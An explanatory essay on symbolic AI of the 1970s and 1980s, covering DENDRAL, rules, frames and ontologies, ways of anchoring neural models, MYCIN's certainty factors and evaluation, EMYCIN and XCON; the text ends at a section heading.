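# Rules, Frames and Ontologies: Symbolic AI of the 1970s and 1980s and Its Use with Neural Models

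## What symbolic AI was, and its three ways of writing knowledge down

Symbolic AI represents knowledge in discrete, human-readable symbols and reasons by manipulating them according to rules. It was the main approach in AI research from the mid-1950s until the 1990s. It peaked commercially in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that give specialist advice in a narrow domain by applying stored knowledge, most of which came from interviews with human experts.

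Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples. The best known are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Anyone can read the assumptions in a symbolic program, but someone had to type in each one. A neural network learns far more than any team could type in, but stores it as numbers that mean little to a reader. Researchers have therefore long tried to "anchor" neural models by tying them to explicit knowledge. Anchoring can refer to several rather different arrangements, which have different expected benefits.

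### From general methods to stored knowledge

Early symbolic programs relied on general methods of reasoning. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon introduced in 1959, broke a goal into subgoals whatever the subject. Resolution, a proof procedure of the 1960s, applied one uniform step to any problem stated in logic. Researchers hoped that a few such techniques would be enough. Goldstein and Papert (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, described how that hope faded at MIT and elsewhere after a decade of experience showed that uniform search was "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that required a lot of knowledge. They saw the field moving from a "power" strategy, which looks for stronger general methods, to a "knowledge" strategy, which looks for better ways to store and use particular facts.

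General search becomes impractical when the number of possibilities grows quickly, as it does in chemistry. Amines are compounds built around a nitrogen atom. The simple chain-like amines have 8 possible structures with four carbon atoms, 1,238 with ten, and more than 14 million with twenty. A program that tries every structure soon stops being useful as the molecules get larger.

DENDRAL, the first major program built on the knowledge strategy, dealt with this problem. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, wanted a scientific task on which to study how people form hypotheses, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data. The instrument breaks up a chemical sample with an electron beam and measures how abundant the fragments of each mass are. Carl Djerassi, an authority on the technique, watched an early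 demonstration and, as Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recall in *DENDRAL*, "saw how stupid the program was". The project then needed to identify what Djerassi knew that the program lacked, so chemists from his laboratory worked almost daily with Bruce Buchanan, a project member, to turn that knowledge into rules.

The program worked in three stages. A planner searched the spectrum for clues about parts of the molecule. A generator listed every structure that fitted the plan, without repeats. A predictor then worked out the spectrum each candidate should produce and ranked the candidates by how well those spectra matched the real one.

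*On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) gives some of the planner's rules, including one for ketones. In a ketone, a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom sits between two carbon chains, and this central group has a mass of 28. The molecule tends to break on one side of the group or the other. Each break leaves a fragment that includes the group, so the masses of the two possible fragments add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. The planner looked for a pair of peaks with that sum, at least one of them high, and for a high peak 28 below each, produced by the bare chains. For 3-hexanone, which has a mass of 100, the pair lies at 57 and 71, which sum to 128, and the chains appear at 29 and 43. Ninety-one structures share its chemical formula, but after planning, the generator produced only the correct one.

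An earlier design applied the general theory of fragmentation directly, running the predictor on every partly built structure. This failed because the predictor was slow and because the theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the generator built from the centre outwards. The program improved when the team rewrote the same theory as recognition rules for each chemical family. They estimated that these rules solved some problems up to thirty thousand times faster than the program's most general methods.

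Feigenbaum (1977) concluded from this work, in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, that "in the knowledge is the power". He argued that a program performs well mainly because of the specialist knowledge it holds, and only secondarily because of its method of inference. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, called this the Knowledge Principle and illustrated it with a twenty-carbon amine. Counting every arrangement of its atoms gives about 42.9 million structures. The rules of chemical bonding cut that to 14.7 million, rules for reading the mass spectrum to 1.28 million, further chemistry to 1.07 million, and rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data to one.

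The example proves a little less than it seems to, because the last and largest cut needed data from a second instrument as well as new rules. Feigenbaum and colleagues had said in 1971 that the mass spectrum alone could not settle such cases, even for human experts. Their view of general methods was also more cautious than the later slogan. They reported the claim that general problem-solvers are "too weak" for high performance as one extreme position, and proposed a mixture in which specialist rules narrow a general search and the general method takes over where no specialist exists. Outside the few families for which it had rules, DENDRAL performed like a novice or worse. Lindsay and colleagues concede that its success, set against the failures of general systems, did not show which approach was better.

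Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks were narrow enough for a program to perform competently with 50 to 1,000 if-then rules. This made the approach attractive in practice, because a small team could collect that many rules.

### One fact, written three ways

Three ways of writing knowledge down mattered most in symbolic AI. One example can illustrate all three: birds generally fly, penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, and Pip is a penguin.

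A production rule is an if-then statement whose "then" part a program concludes or carries out when the "if" part matches the known facts. In this form the knowledge might read:

```
RULE 1   IF   the animal is a penguin
         THEN conclude that it cannot fly

RULE 2   IF   the animal is a bird
         THEN conclude that it can fly
```

Pip is both a penguin and a bird, so both rules match. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe the simplest way to settle such conflicts, which is to put the rules in a fixed order and use the first that matches. If the program stops as soon as it has an answer, it concludes that Pip can't fly when the penguin rule comes first, and that Pip can fly when the order is reversed. The alternative is to add "and is not a penguin" to Rule 2, then add similar exceptions for ostriches, kiwis and birds with broken wings.

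Rules make it easy to add expertise one piece at a time. Davis and King thought rules were well suited to subjects made up of many separate situations, such as clinical medicine, and awkward where a few unifying laws cover everything, as in much of physics. They also found rules a poor fit for processes with many interdependent steps. In the simplest systems, one rule can affect another only by changing the shared store of facts, so a long procedure is scattered across the rule set.

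A frame is a data structure for a typical object or situation, made of named slots that hold fillers, often with default values. Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed the idea in the mid-1970s.

```
BIRD      kind of: animal     covering: feathers     can fly: yes (default)
PENGUIN   kind of: bird       can fly: no
PIP       a: penguin
```

To find out whether Pip can fly, a program looks in Pip's own frame, finds nothing, moves up to PENGUIN, finds "no" and stops. To find Pip's covering, it goes one step further, to BIRD, and returns "feathers", which nobody had to enter separately for penguins.

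Defaults also help programs interpret ambiguous sentences. Goldstein and Papert compare "John tickled the girl with the feather" with "John tickled the girl with the funny nose". Grammatically, either the feather or the nose could be what John used to tickle the girl or something that belongs to her. A frame for tickling, with a slot for the instrument and feathers as a typical filler, would let a program prefer the feather as the instrument and reject the nose.

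The same feature is also a weakness, because if any lower frame can overrule a default, knowing that something is a bird never guarantees anything about it. An author could give PENGUIN a covering of fur, and the program would accept it.

An ontology is an explicit specification of the concepts of a domain and the relations among them, meant for people and programs to share. Many ontologies use a description logic, a formal language for defining concepts from which a program can deduce which concept includes which. In the usual notation ⊑ means "every member of the left-hand class belongs to the right-hand class", ≡ means "is by definition", ⊓ means "and", and ¬ means "not":

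```
Penguin         ⊑  Bird ⊓ ¬FlyingAnimal
FlightlessBird  ≡  Bird ⊓ ¬FlyingAnimal
```

A program can deduce from these two lines that every penguin is a flightless bird, even though nobody wrote that down. It can also find mistakes. If someone adds Bird ⊑ FlyingAnimal, meaning that every bird flies, then every penguin would have to both be and not be a flying animal, so the program reports that the class of penguins can have no members. A program using the rules and frames above would not have detected the contradiction.

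A standard description logic cannot express "birds generally fly". The author has to drop the statement or restrict it to a class of which it is strictly true. Ontologies are therefore good for shared definitions and consistency but bad for rules of thumb, which are most of what experts offer. Builders often combined different ways of writing knowledge down. Commercial tools of the 1980s such as KEE used frames to describe things and rules to reason about them.

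### Where the knowledge sits

A program's stored rules, facts and definitions make up its knowledge base, and the inference engine is the general program that applies them to the facts of a case. An engine can reason forward or backward. Forward chaining starts from the known facts ("Pip is a penguin") and draws whatever conclusions the rules allow. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion ("Pip cannot fly"), finds a rule that would establish it, and then checks or asks whether Pip is a penguin.

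Lindsay and colleagues credit the DENDRAL programs with being the first to keep a separate knowledge base that people could edit without changing the code that used it. The clearest early demonstration of the benefit was PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. According to Feigenbaum, the engineers took MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, removed its rules about infectious disease and used what remained as PUFF's engine. They added 55 rules about lungs, which they worked out over 100 cases with one specialist, who gave less than 50 hours. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert readings roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required. The test measured agreement with an expert rather than whether the diagnoses were correct, but it showed that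 an engine built for one branch of medicine could serve another.

A neural network has no such division. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a figure. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the outputs fit the examples. A single unit that estimates whether an animal can fly might compute

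z = −1 + 0.5f + 4w − 3m,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where f is 1 if the animal has feathers and 0 if not, w is its relative wing length, m is its relative body mass, and p is the estimated probability that it flies. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.) A robin with f = 1, w = 0.9 and m = 0.1 gets z = 2.8 and p = 0.94. A penguin with f = 1, w = 0.2 and m = 0.9 gets z = −2.4 and p = 0.08.

The unit gives the right answer for the penguin, although no line states that penguins cannot fly. The answer comes from all the weights together. The unit also gives a sensible probability for a new bird such as an emu, whereas a rule base with no emu rule would fall back on "birds fly". Errors are harder to correct, though. Reducing the weight on wing length from 4 to 3 to correct the answer for another bird also lowers the robin's probability from 0.94 to 0.87. A language model has billions of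 weights or more, and changing one can affect answers on any subject.

Both kinds of system can learn. Feigenbaum describes META-DENDRAL, a companion program that inferred fragmentation rules from the spectra of known molecules, and expert chemists judged some of those rules excellent. The team built it partly because acquiring knowledge had proved to be the bottleneck in building such programs. But META-DENDRAL expressed what it learned as rules that a chemist could read, dispute and delete one by one.

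### Four ways to anchor a neural model

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. Explicit knowledge can enter such a system in four ways, and "anchoring" means something different in each.

A knowledge base can supply facts to a language model. Before the model answers a question about Pip the penguin, another program looks up penguins in the knowledge base and adds the entry to the model's input. The model's weights don't change, and the fact is easy to update, but there is no guarantee that the model will use it.

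It can constrain training. Networks learn by reducing a number, the loss, that measures their errors, and a designer can add a term that grows when the outputs break a rule. If a network estimates both the probability that a picture shows a penguin and the probability that the animal can fly, a simple version is

loss = error on the examples + λ × p(penguin) × p(can fly)

where λ sets how much the rule counts. An output of 0.9 for penguin and 0.8 for flying adds 0.72λ. If training brings the second figure down to 0.1, the term falls to 0.09λ. The rule shapes the weights and then drops out: once training ends, no part of the system consults it, and an unusual picture may still produce a flying penguin. Some designs build the rule into the network's structure instead, so that no output can violate it.

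A separate symbolic program can check a neural model's answers and pass them, reject them or send them back. The rules apply to every answer, however odd the input. But the program catches only errors that the rules cover, and it depends on a correct translation of the answer into symbols it can handle. DENDRAL's predictor had a similar job, but DENDRAL's generator listed every structure that the plan allowed, so the right one was on the list if the plan was sound. A language model's proposals may not include the right answer, so a checker may reject ten wrong answers and leave the user with none.

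Or it can approximate what the network has learned. The knowledge starts in the network, and a researcher looks for an explicit approximation, a written formula or set of rules that closely reproduces the network's representations or behaviour within a stated range. The flying unit is small enough to work out by hand. For any feathered animal, p exceeds one half exactly when 4w − 3m is greater than 0.5. This rule is exact for the unit, and a person can read it and test it against real birds. For a large network, the formula will usually cover one part of the behaviour, over the inputs the researcher examined, and it may fail on other inputs.

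## MYCIN: medical advice from several hundred rules

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s. The group's leaders included Bruce Buchanan, who had helped turn chemists' knowledge into rules for DENDRAL, and Edward Shortliffe, who wrote his dissertation on MYCIN. In their 1984 book *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe collected the project's papers and assessed what had worked.

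A laboratory may need a day or two to identify the organism causing an infection. A very sick patient can't wait that long, so the doctor has to choose drugs that cover both the most likely causes and the most dangerous ones. The Stanford team wanted to know whether rules alone could represent the expertise needed to make that choice. Much of DENDRAL's chemical knowledge was in ordinary program code, whereas MYCIN eventually had about 450 rules and about a thousand more facts in tables.

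### One patient, forty-three questions

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session from June 1978 about a real patient, a 34-year-old man whom Stanford doctors had treated without the program's help.

Every question in the session traces back to one top-level rule. In simplified form, the rule is to choose the best therapy after gathering the culture results and current drugs, working out which organisms need treatment, and considering organisms that no culture has shown. MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, so each premise of this rule became a goal. For each goal, the program tried the rules on a stored list of those relevant to it, and their premises became goals in turn. When the program reached a fact that had to come from the doctor, it asked the doctor a question.

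The hospital had one culture pending, of the fluid around the patient's brain and spinal cord, and a smear of that fluid had shown no organisms. The user reported headaches and neurological signs, so MYCIN took the infection to be meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. It then asked for laboratory figures, which included a protein level of 280 in the fluid and a white blood cell count of 1.9 (in thousands), which is low. By this point it was looking for organisms that might be present although nobody had seen them. One of the rules for that goal, shortened here, was:

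```
RULE 545
IF    the infection is meningitis
AND   the smear showed no organisms
AND   the infection is bacterial
AND   the patient has not had neurosurgery
AND   the patient is more than 10 days old
AND   the patient caught the infection in hospital
THEN  E. coli may be a cause (0.75)
      (and three other bacteria, each with its own number)
```

MYCIN had established the first five premises of a rule. To test the sixth, it displayed question 35, on whether the patient had caught the meningitis in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY. The program listed the five established premises, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow. The user then typed HOW 2.3 to see how MYCIN had established item 2.3, that the infection was bacterial. MYCIN listed seven rules that had contributed to this conclusion, with a running total of the evidence after each. When the user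 typed HOW 2.5, about the patient's age, the program reported that the user had given the age as 34 in answer to question 2.

The user then answered yes, and the rule took effect. Question 39 was whether the patient had burns. This time WHY brought up a rule linking serious burns to the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. A second WHY brought up the top rule, which showed that the program was looking for organisms to choose a treatment.

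After asking 43 questions, MYCIN named four bacteria that the treatment should cover and recommended two drugs, ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated from the patient's weight of 70 kilograms. When the user asked for an alternative without ampicillin, the program offered penicillin with gentamicin and rated the two plans as equivalent.

MYCIN's search differed from the simple backward chaining described in the previous section. Because most rules gave only partial evidence, MYCIN tried every rule for a goal instead of stopping at the first one that succeeded. It also widened its goals. Rule 545 depends on whether the infection is bacterial, but the program set out to determine the type of infection, and so weighed viral, fungal and tubercular causes as well. A few rules ran forward to avoid pointless questions. For example, as soon as the user entered "male", the program concluded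 that the patient was not pregnant.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, described how MYCIN answered WHY and HOW. The programmers built all the rules from about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into readable text, including one that a doctor had just added. During a session it kept a tree of its goals, which recorded whether the program had asked the user or tried rules for each goal, and where a rule had failed. The program answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it.

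MYCIN showed the user the same rule it was running, whereas a language model's explanation of its answer isn't guaranteed to describe how it produced that answer. Rule 545 also named its author, Victor Yu, a physician on the project, so a doctor who disagreed knew which line to dispute and who had written it.

### Certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules were yes-or-no statements, but the infectious-disease specialists who advised the MYCIN team used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The team therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number from −1 (the conclusion is definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), with 0 meaning no evidence either way. In effect, the team asked the expert how much more strongly he would believe the conclusion once he knew the premises held.

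The program needed two pieces of arithmetic. To apply a rule, it took the certainty of the weakest premise and multiplied it by the rule's factor. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive results x and y, it combined them as

x + y(1 − x)

Suppose a rule has a certainty factor of 0.7 and two premises, one with certainty 1.0 and the other 0.8. MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the lower of the two certainties, so the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.4, it adds 40 per cent of the difference between 0.56 and 1, which gives 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736. The result is the same whichever rule is applied first.

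The figures in the typescript fit this arithmetic. The first rule to suggest that the patient's infection was bacterial left the total at 0.19. The next rule, which Clancey (1983) reproduces in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, counts a protein level between 200 and 300 as 0.4 towards a bacterial cause. That gives 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.51, which is what MYCIN printed. After five more rules the total was 0.98. This was the weakest premise of Rule 545, so E. coli received 0.98 × 0.75, or about 0.74. Another rule, on low white blood cell counts, also gave E. coli about 0.74, and combining the two values brought it to 0.93.

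MYCIN at first handled conflicting evidence by combining the support for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracting the second figure from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book, describes a problem with this method. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single contrary rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored premises at 0.2 or below, to avoid questioning the doctor for very little gain, so one contrary rule could cancel any number of supporting ones. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two figures, which gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995, for the same evidence.

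### What the numbers meant

Shortliffe and Buchanan tried to ground certainty factors in probability. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis, they defined the factor as the rise in its probability divided by the largest rise possible:

(P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here h is the hypothesis and e the evidence. If a disease has a probability of 0.2 and a test result raises it to 0.8, the factor is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

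Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that the MYCIN team had partly reinvented standard probability theory and made some assumptions they hadn't noticed. Their combining formula follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both across the whole population and separately among people with and without the disease. This restricts the certainty factors far more than a doctor writing rules would guess. For instance, if one finding proves a disease, any finding independent of it in this sense can have no diagnostic value. In another of Adams's examples, a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one rule for it has a factor of 0.7. The factor of a second rule for the same disease then cannot exceed about 0.04 without pushing the probability above 1, but MYCIN's experts were free to assign 0.7 and 0.4 to two such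 rules.

Adams gave an example in which certainty factors also rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, because the factor measures the change in belief rather than the resulting probability.

In 1986 David Heckerman, also at Stanford, took the criticism further by showing that the original definition was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine factors. He also found interpretations under which those formulas make sense. One uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. If a supporting factor equals 1 minus 1 divided by that ratio, MYCIN's formula amounts to multiplying the ratios, as Bayes' theorem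 requires. In the worked example above, 0.56 corresponds to a ratio of 2.27 and 0.4 to 1.67. Their product is 3.79, which converts back to 0.736.

On this reading, the probability of disease after a total of 0.736 depends on its probability beforehand. If one patient in ten has the disease, the evidence raises the probability to about 30 per cent, and if one in two has it, to 79 per cent. The reading also requires that the pieces of evidence be independent once one knows whether the patient has the disease, and that no fact lead to the same conclusion by two routes. Heckerman thought these conditions rarely held in practice. They didn't hold in MYCIN, whose developers wanted overlapping rules so that a missing test result would not prevent a diagnosis. When all the results were available, the program could count related evidence twice, and the rule writers had to allow for this by hand.

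The certainty factors also mixed likelihood with importance. A rule that suggested *Pseudomonas* in burned patients left out other organisms that infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's factor therefore reflected the danger of missing *Pseudomonas* as well as how often it occurs. I think this was a more serious defect than the faulty derivation, since nobody could check such a number against hospital records.

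The team did test how much the exact values mattered. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper, both members of the project, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With five steps, for example, a factor could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. They then checked whether MYCIN's list of organisms and its treatment had changed:

| Steps in the scale | Cases with a changed list of organisms (of 10) | Cases with the same treatment (of 10) |
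|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |

Even when the rules' strengths were limited to 0, 0.5 and 1, the treatment stayed the same for seven patients. The team concluded that experts needed only four or five degrees of strength, and that the content of the rules mattered more than their numerical strengths.

This stability came partly from medicine, since one drug often covers many organisms and a different list of organisms may lead to the same prescription. It also came from the rule base, where chains of reasoning were short and a single rule often settled a question. Adams had suspected this and warned that the method might do badly in other fields. Rounding is a mild kind of error because it keeps the factors roughly in order, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an expert had misjudged which evidence was strong.

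Not everyone on the project thought the certainty factors were harmless. Yu's meningitis rules included many small factors, such as 0.05 and 0.1, which were meant to add up until they crossed the 0.2 threshold. In a 1976 exchange of messages, Clancey objected that such rules could not stand alone as pieces of knowledge, since each had an effect only in combination with others. Yu replied that the findings were independent and that the system was certainly sensitive to the factors in his rules. The dispute was about whether an author can write one rule without thinking about the others.

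### Ten hard cases, judged blind

*The Problem of Evaluation* describes the team's first two evaluations of MYCIN. In each, specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved of about 75 per cent of it. The team had hoped for 90 per cent. But the reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and one remarked that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The results were also hard to interpret because nobody knew what score a human expert would get under the same conditions.

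*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten diagnostically difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. The team ran the written case summaries through MYCIN and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

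| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
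| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. Like MYCIN, the treating doctors never missed a treatable cause, but they did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN, by contrast, prescribed penicillin alone in the three cases where it failed to win a majority, and many of the raters wanted a second drug or a different combination.

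The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on these cases, but it doesn't show that the program was better. The gap between MYCIN and the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, and there were only ten patients, whom the physician had chosen for difficulty and variety. The ratings also measured agreement with experts, who often disagreed with one another. In a later analysis of the same data, Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, found that two raters gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59 per cent of the time. When he scored the raters against one another, they averaged about 70 per cent, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. Disagreement among experts also affects recent tests of language models on medical cases.

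The study also left out much of a doctor's work. MYCIN received tidy summaries that a person had prepared, and the raters judged only its choice of drugs. Yu and colleagues said that cost, legal liability, acceptance by doctors and effects on patients remained open questions.

### Why it never reached the wards

The team intended to test MYCIN in the hospital but never did, and it stopped developing the infectious-disease rules in 1978. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, the editors say they were naive to expect that a program that solved a real problem well would find users.

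A session usually required 50 or 60 typed answers, and the number grew with the rule base. Much of the information was already stored on other computers in the same building, but MYCIN had no connection to them. A doctor who knew the crucial fact could not enter it until the program reached the right question. Phoning a specialist was easier. Doctors at a teaching hospital also needed the help less, or didn't want it, so the team ended up designing for physicians elsewhere whom it rarely met.

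MYCIN also faced practical obstacles. It ran only in a version of the Lisp programming language that needed large research computers, which hospitals did not have. Medical funders wanted a finished product, and after the first three years only the computer-science side received funding. By 1977 the medical collaborators were moving on to other work.

MYCIN also had gaps that would have been unacceptable in a hospital. When John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told it that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a foetus, it accepted the answer. This is an example of brittleness, abrupt failure on cases that the knowledge base does not cover.

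None of these problems shows that rules were the wrong way to represent medical knowledge. Some of the team later built ONCOCIN, a program for planning cancer treatment, which took its data from the flow sheet that doctors already filled in. The editors report that physicians could be persuaded to use it. I think MYCIN's interface and the effort of entering data do more to explain why doctors never adopted it than the quality of its advice does.

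### What the rules left out

The most probing criticism of MYCIN's knowledge came from an attempt to teach with it. Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that taught from MYCIN's rules. He expected the rules to make sense to students, since experts had written them and MYCIN could print them in English, but students found them hard to learn from.

One of MYCIN's rules prohibits prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug binds into growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, which people regard as a harm. The rule includes the age limit and the prohibition but leaves out these reasons. MYCIN followed it correctly but could not explain to a student why it was true. As Clancey points out, it also could not identify cases where the rule should be broken. A doctor who knows that the harm is stained teeth will give the drug if the infection might otherwise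 kill the child.

Strategy was missing as well. Consider a simplified version of another rule:

```
RULE 535
IF    the infection is meningitis
AND   only circumstantial evidence is available
AND   the infection is bacterial
AND   the patient is over 17
AND   the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  pneumococcus (0.3) or E. coli (0.2) may be a cause
```

The order of these five premises controlled what MYCIN did, although it made no logical difference. The program checked for meningitis, then for a bacterial cause, and only then for particular bacteria, so the sequence followed a sensible method of diagnosis, which is to begin with the broad category and narrow it down. The age premise kept the program from asking whether a small child drank alcohol. The rule stated neither the method nor the purpose of the age premise, so a WHY question could not reveal them. The order in which MYCIN tried the rules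 for a goal had even less meaning, since it depended on when people had typed them in. A student who asked why the program had inquired about alcohol before steroids could have been given only that explanation.

MYCIN's rules also expressed many kinds of connection in the same if-then form. The closing chapter of the 1984 book lists several that MYCIN did not distinguish, including chance associations, statistical correlations, causes, definitions and statements that one thing is a type of another. For example, "Streptomycin can cause deafness" and "viral meningitis is a kind of infection" both become if-then rules. Clancey found that the knowledge base nowhere stated that E. coli is a bacterium. MYCIN did store a written justification and literature references with some rules, but only as text to print, and the program could not reason about them.

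MYCIN gave good advice despite these gaps, and Clancey did not claim otherwise. When he asked physicians to justify rules they relied on, they often struggled. He came to think that experts skip the intermediate steps because those steps rarely change from case to case, and that a program that always reasoned from causes would be slow to reach a diagnosis. The missing knowledge matters in unusual cases, in teaching, and when someone has to revise the rules. For example, a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried the organism there. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of this, but a rule based only on travel will miss it.

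Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganized MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN. It kept the medical facts in explicit hierarchies and stated the diagnostic strategy separately, in general rules such as one to pursue any unusual causes. Untangling the original rules took many hours of work with the people who had written them.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) still defended separating strategy, structure and supporting reasons, but he had grown wary of making everything explicit. For example, NEOMYCIN might replace a loose instruction to ask general questions first with the exact conditions under which a doctor does so. The program then needs more facts about each situation, and may fail to apply the instruction where it would have helped. Clancey had also stopped thinking of a knowledge base as expertise moved from a doctor's head into a machine.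 He wrote that his old printout of "What Mycin Knows" would have been better labelled as the team's representations of what its doctors knew.

### EMYCIN, the reusable shell

PUFF, the lung-function program, ran on EMYCIN, a reusable shell, meaning an expert system without its knowledge base. Van Melle (1979) presented EMYCIN in *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* as a tool for writing new consultation programs. It supplied backward chaining, certainty factors, the explanation commands and aids for entering and checking rules. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, the main change was that the designers now concentrated on the people who build systems and left the part that users see much as it was.

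Other EMYCIN systems covered blood-clotting disorders, complications of pregnancy, electronics and tax advice. SACON advised engineers on how to analyse the strength of a structure. All its rules had a certainty factor of 1, so certainty factors were optional. Companies later sold similar shells.

A shell saved the work of programming an engine, but someone still had to collect the knowledge, which the editors regarded by 1984 as the critical bottleneck. Their attempts to let experts enter rules without an engineer's help had mostly failed, except in very simple subjects. They also had no method for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts, so they appointed one person, a "czar", to keep the knowledge base consistent.

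EMYCIN suited problems in which the user supplies one fixed set of data and the program picks conclusions from a list written in advance, such as MYCIN's list of 120 organisms. The shell did poorly where the answer had to be built up from parts, or where new data kept arriving. Even MYCIN's last step, finding a small set of drugs that covers every suspected organism without harming the patient, did not fit into ordinary rules, so the team wrote special procedures for it.

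## XCON: configuring computers with thousands of rules

XCON was an expert system for a kind of task that EMYCIN handled poorly, building up an answer from parts. It took a customer's order for a VAX computer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and worked out how to assemble the machine. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began writing it in December 1978 under the name R1. DEC started using it in manufacturing in January 1980, and it became the standard example of an expert system that made money.

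### From an order to a machine

DEC let customers choose from a long list of options for its processors, so most of the systems it shipped were one of a kind. A typical VAX had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives, controllers and cables, and about a fifth of orders left out something the machine needed. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, describes this step as a bottleneck that the company had repeatedly failed to automate.

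McDermott's *R1* (1980) divided the job into adding whatever the order lacked and deciding where every component should go. Both parts required detailed knowledge of the components. DEC offered about 420 of them for the VAX-11/780, the first model, and each had roughly eight properties that a configurer needed to know, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support. That makes more than 3,300 facts, not counting the rules for combining components.

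One choice often forced others. A massbus, the channel that linked disk and tape drives to the processor, could take up to eight drives. A ninth drive needed a second massbus with its own adaptor. If the machine then had four adaptors, including those for the other kind of channel, it also needed an extra cabinet.

XCON used forward chaining because the order supplied nearly all the facts at the start. It began with the components and applied rules to extend the configuration one step at a time until it was complete. Backward chaining would have needed a list of possible conclusions, and nobody could list every possible VAX configuration.

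McDermott had expected the program to propose placements, test them and undo the bad ones. It rarely needed to, because at almost every step the available facts were enough to tell whether a placement was acceptable, and the work could be ordered so that each decision affected only parts of the machine that the program had not yet configured. For example, XCON assigned secondary tape drives to the master drives that controlled them before it assigned anything to a massbus, because the number of master drives helped determine how many massbuses the machine needed. Human configurers, especially novices, often made such decisions in the wrong order and had to go back.

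The one exception was placing circuit boards for slower devices on a shared channel called the unibus. The boards had an ideal sequence that depended on their priority and speed. Fitting them into a limited space is a packing problem, and no one knows a general way to solve those without some trial and error. XCON tried the ideal sequence first, then slightly worse sequences that saved space, then any sequence that fitted. If none worked, it added another box to the order and started that part again.

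### Match, select, act

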